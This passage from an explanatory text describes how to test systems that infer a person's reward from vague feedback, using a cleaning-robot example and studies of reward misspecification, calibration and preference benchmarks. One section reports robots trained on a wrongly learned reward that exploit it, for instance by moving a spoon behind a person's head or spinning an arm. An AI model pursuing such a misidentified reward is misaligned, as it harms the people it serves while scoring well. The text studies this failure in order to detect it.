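| Honestly | 3 | −1 | −2 | (2, 1, −3) | Tidy slowly |
| Adds 2 to everything | 5 | 1 | 0 | (3, 2, −2) | Tidy slowly |
| Never goes below zero | 3 | 0 | 0 | (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) | Either |
| Compares each run with the one before | 5 | −4 | −1 | (1, 4, −5) | Finish quickly |
| The same, with the runs in reverse order | 4 | 1 | −5 | (5, −1, −4) | Tidy slowly |

In every row the learned weights reproduce the scores exactly, so checking the robot's errors on remarks it has already heard wouldn't reveal the failure. The engineer can detect it by comparing the learned weights with the true ones. Comparing the last two rows also provides a clue, since changing the order of the runs shouldn't change what the robot learns about the weights. This second comparison would work with a real owner.

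The error in the inferred reward depends on how the person departs from the assumed model. Slightly generous feedback, for example, causes only a small error in each weight. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. An engineer can check which result describes a system by making the simulated owner depart slightly further from the model in each test and plotting the error in the inferred reward.

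*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that irrationality itself harms reward inference far less than wrongly using the default assumption that people make random errors. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one farther away. A learner that assumes they saw both will infer that the nearby one is almost as good.

The learner can also be wrong about what the person was able to say. Suppose the cleaning robot's app offers only two buttons, "good job" and "thanks". If the robot believes the owner could also have complained, it will take "thanks" as mild approval, even though it was the least positive response available. In the most extreme case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes, this kind of error makes the learner update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

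### Predicting judgements on new runs

The engineer doesn't know a real owner's weights but can hold back some of the owner's remarks and have the robot predict them. Choosing those remarks at random makes the test too easy. The learned weights in the first table correctly predict every further remark on the two familiar runs, apart from noise, but are off by 2.67 points for vacuuming quickly. The engineer should hold back whole kinds of run, so that the robot has to predict judgements of combinations it hasn't tried.

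The robot should also score higher than a copy of itself that never heard the owner's feedback. Guo, Li and colleagues (*Towards Natural Personalization*, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite four-way multiple-choice questions about users' preferences without showing it the conversations. It got 56% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When a user disliked something, the three wrong options often shared the disliked feature, so the right one stood out. On true-or-false versions, which don't allow such comparisons, the model got 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

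The inferred reward fails this test if its predictions are good for familiar runs but poor for new combinations. If the copy without feedback predicts just as well, the accuracy comes from the prior.

### Separating features that used to occur together

A robot can pass the prediction test and still act badly, because acting on a reward takes it to situations nobody judged. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They learned each reward from 52,326 comparisons between trajectories, checked it on held-out comparisons, and then trained a robot to maximise it.

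| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward increased as the spoon moved in that direction, rather than as it got closer to the mouth. In the training data these happened together, but the learned reward was even higher when the spoon moved behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun.

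Poor behaviour could also mean that training failed to find the best actions. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both robots with the learned reward. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45.0 and the arm trained on the true reward scored 3.4, so the learned reward was at fault. They also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of how well the robot would behave, and that adding irrelevant features to the input made the results worse.

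Tidiness and speed occurred together on the cleaning robot's first afternoon, but a buried desk separates them. To find other such situations, the engineer can list the candidate weights that fit the remarks and look for a room in which the best run depends on which weights are used. *CRED* (2026) automates a similar search. It designs new environments in which to ask people for comparisons, and infers their rewards more accurately and efficiently than earlier methods. Once the robot has learned from a situation, the engineer needs a new one for the test.

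### Checking the stated uncertainty

About 70% of the claims to which the robot assigns 70% confidence should be true. The engineer can check this by simulating many owners, grouping the robot's claims by confidence, and counting how many in each group are true.

Suppose the robot assumes a noise variance of 1, but the owners' moods make the real variance 4. After many remarks on a run, the robot's 90% intervals for the run's worth will contain the true value only about 59% of the time. More remarks won't fix this, because the intervals shrink as fast as the errors do.

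If the engineer draws the simulated owners from the robot's own prior and has them follow its speaker model, correct code will always pass, so a pass gives no information about real owners. Good average calibration can also hide errors about individual owners. The robot with the manufacturer's confident prior, which assumes that people like all three features, may be well calibrated across typical customers. But after "good job" (+3) and "not great" (−1), it would still give only a 16% chance that the owner with weights (2, 1, −3) dislikes the vacuum at all.

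### Testing with live people

The literal model from the shape-collecting game did better with live teachers, who can respond to the learner, than on replayed messages. Such a gain may come from the person learning to talk to the robot, so the engineer should also test an untrained copy with the same person at the end, as Chen and colleagues did. If the copy shows as much improvement as the trained robot, the gain came from the person's learning.

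Test results also depend on how much feedback people volunteer. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote summaries for simulated users with three hidden preferences. When the user only answered questions, GPT-4o-mini satisfied all three preferences in 64% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of text. When the user could also comment on drafts, this rose to 98% to 100%. A system tested with talkative volunteers may therefore do much worse with an owner who only says "good job".

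With live people, there is no known true reward to compare the inferred one against. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people's explicit preferences among chatbots agreed with their behaviour, such as which one they replied to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time. A questionnaire and a record of use could therefore support opposite conclusions about the same system. One control would be to run the robot for a day on another owner's weights without telling either owner. If people are just as pleased, the robot has learned what owners like in general.

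The owner's wishes may also change during the test. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. If the robot's predictions get worse over several months, it may have learned the original reward correctly but not detected that the owner's wishes had changed.

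### The dispute over feedback in ordinary chats

Two studies of chatbot feedback seem to disagree about whether the content of a complaint is useful, and much of the disagreement is about how to test whether it is.

In the study mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten either with or without seeing the user's complaint. Each training set had 20,000 conversations. Two sources of chats and two models gave four comparisons on each benchmark, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions. It lowered scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. In the worst case, Mistral-7B's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

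Training on complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or it may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which is a mistake when the request already states everything the user wants.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested simulated feedback without training a model. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant a specific error in good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, with four kinds of error for each question. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without the feedback, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether they had fixed the error. The researchers used a smaller sample for the two vaguer kinds of feedback.

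| Model revising the answer | No feedback | Told only that something is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 60% | 66% | 81% |

Models given full feedback fixed 9 to 32 percentage points more cases than they did without feedback. (Another part of the paper reports a slightly larger gain for Qwen3-8B, from 43% without feedback to 78% with it.) The type of feedback closest to "not great" produced a gain of 3 to 10 points, so even a bare verdict helps a model that can look for the fault itself. On 1,000 complaints from real chats, seeing the full complaint raised the share of resolved cases from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

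Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged which of the two revisions was better. On the real chats, it preferred the revisions written without feedback for both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B. On the planted errors, it preferred them only for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these choices are reasonable, because both revisions may have fixed the problem. But when only the revision written with feedback had fixed it, the judge chose that revision just 55% of the time on planted errors and 34% on real chats for Gemini 3 Flash, and 81% and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

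Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame a preference for stylistic changes and a shared blind spot. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it could have fixed without the feedback, and 72% of the time for errors it had needed the feedback to fix.

The two studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict. One tests whether training on revised answers makes a model better at new questions, and the other tests whether a complaint helps a model fix the answer it was about. The second study also reproduces the first study's finding that a reward model that saw only the original request chose the complaint-informed answer 19% of the time, but the researchers disagree about what that preference means.

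Judge bias may explain part of the loss on WildBench, since a language model scored those answers too. But the same judge usually favoured the complaint-trained models on MT-Bench, so bias alone doesn't fully explain the loss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their finding to hold for training but haven't tested it. Someone could settle this by repeating the training and scoring the models on questions with checkable answers.

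Their evidence from planted errors is stronger than their evidence from real chats. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic check on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real chats (0.24). On real chats, the check also measures whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Before the test, the researchers used a language model to remove complaints that reflected only one user's taste, leaving 48% of the complaints. This filtering makes sense for improving a chatbot for everybody, but anyone trying to learn a single owner's reward would want the complaints they removed.

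### Benchmarks of hidden preferences

Other researchers test whether language models can infer preferences that a user hasn't spelled out. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests models by mentioning a preference early in a long chat, then asking a question whose obvious answer would violate it. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 42 real people who logged 28 to 44 days of their lives and answered 100 questions about their preferences. The researchers filled gaps in the logs with synthetic events.

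| Benchmark | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1-preview, Llama 3, Mistral | Most below 10% after ten turns |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 32% to 98%, depending on the task |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3, two Qwen3 models | Lower scores for less direct preferences |
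| Li and colleagues | 25 OpenAI, Gemini and Claude models; GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on 200 questions | Best of the 25: Claude Opus 4.5, 52.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | Best from the logs alone: 55.0% |

Some of these tests have therefore been run on newer models, which still make many mistakes. In *JARVIS-Bench*, where guessing would score 25%, the models averaged 35% with no information about the person and 47% with the full log. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% when it also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers.

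In a small follow-up, Guo and colleagues gave one of the Qwen3 models the most relevant passages from a long chat history and scored its awareness of the user's preference from 1 to 5. The average score fell as preferences became less direct, from 4.45 when the user had stated the preference, to 3.89 when they had implied it through style, such as a rhetorical question or a metaphor, to 3.70 when it emerged from reports of experience spread over several sessions. The gap was smaller for a system that kept running notes on the user, which averaged 4.48, 4.22 and 4.29 in the same three cases.

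Without such help, the decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. It wasn't statistically reliable for Llama 3.3 or the larger Qwen3 model, perhaps because they seldom used preferences at all. The hints were clear enough that people who read only the relevant conversation chose the right option 98% of the time for preferences implied through style and 96% for reports of experience.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect of wording, with average accuracy falling from 27.9% for explicit preferences to 26.4% for implicit ones. Their questions were also hard because many users' preferences had changed after an event such as a new job. On 200 such questions, GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Gemini 4 Argon 58% when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence stating the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points.

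A model can also score low because it fails to use a preference it could have inferred. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed users' restaurant preferences 7% of the time, but 91% of the time after a reminder to consider them. An engineer should therefore examine the cleaning robot's weights separately from its behaviour.

A model can ask users questions and still miss much of what they want. In a shopping test from *Beyond expert users* (2026), no model recovered more than 54% of what the user wanted. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and in a fifth of its questions it only asked users to confirm what they had already said.

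The users in these benchmarks describe tastes, report experiences, answer questions or leave a record of their choices, so the results don't show how well a model could learn from praise alone, such as "good job".

### What to state about such a system

Anyone who reports on a system that infers reward from vague feedback should state:

- which features the reward can use, and who chose them
- which runs people judged, and which combinations of weights those runs left open
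- the speaker model, including its rule for silence, and what happened when simulated speakers broke it
- the prior, and how the answers changed under a different one
- results in situations that separate familiar features, beside those of the same system without feedback
- how often its confident claims were right, for unusual people as well as on average
- whether the scores came from a known reward, the people themselves or a language model, and which model
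- how many live people took part, for how long, and what they knew about how the system learns
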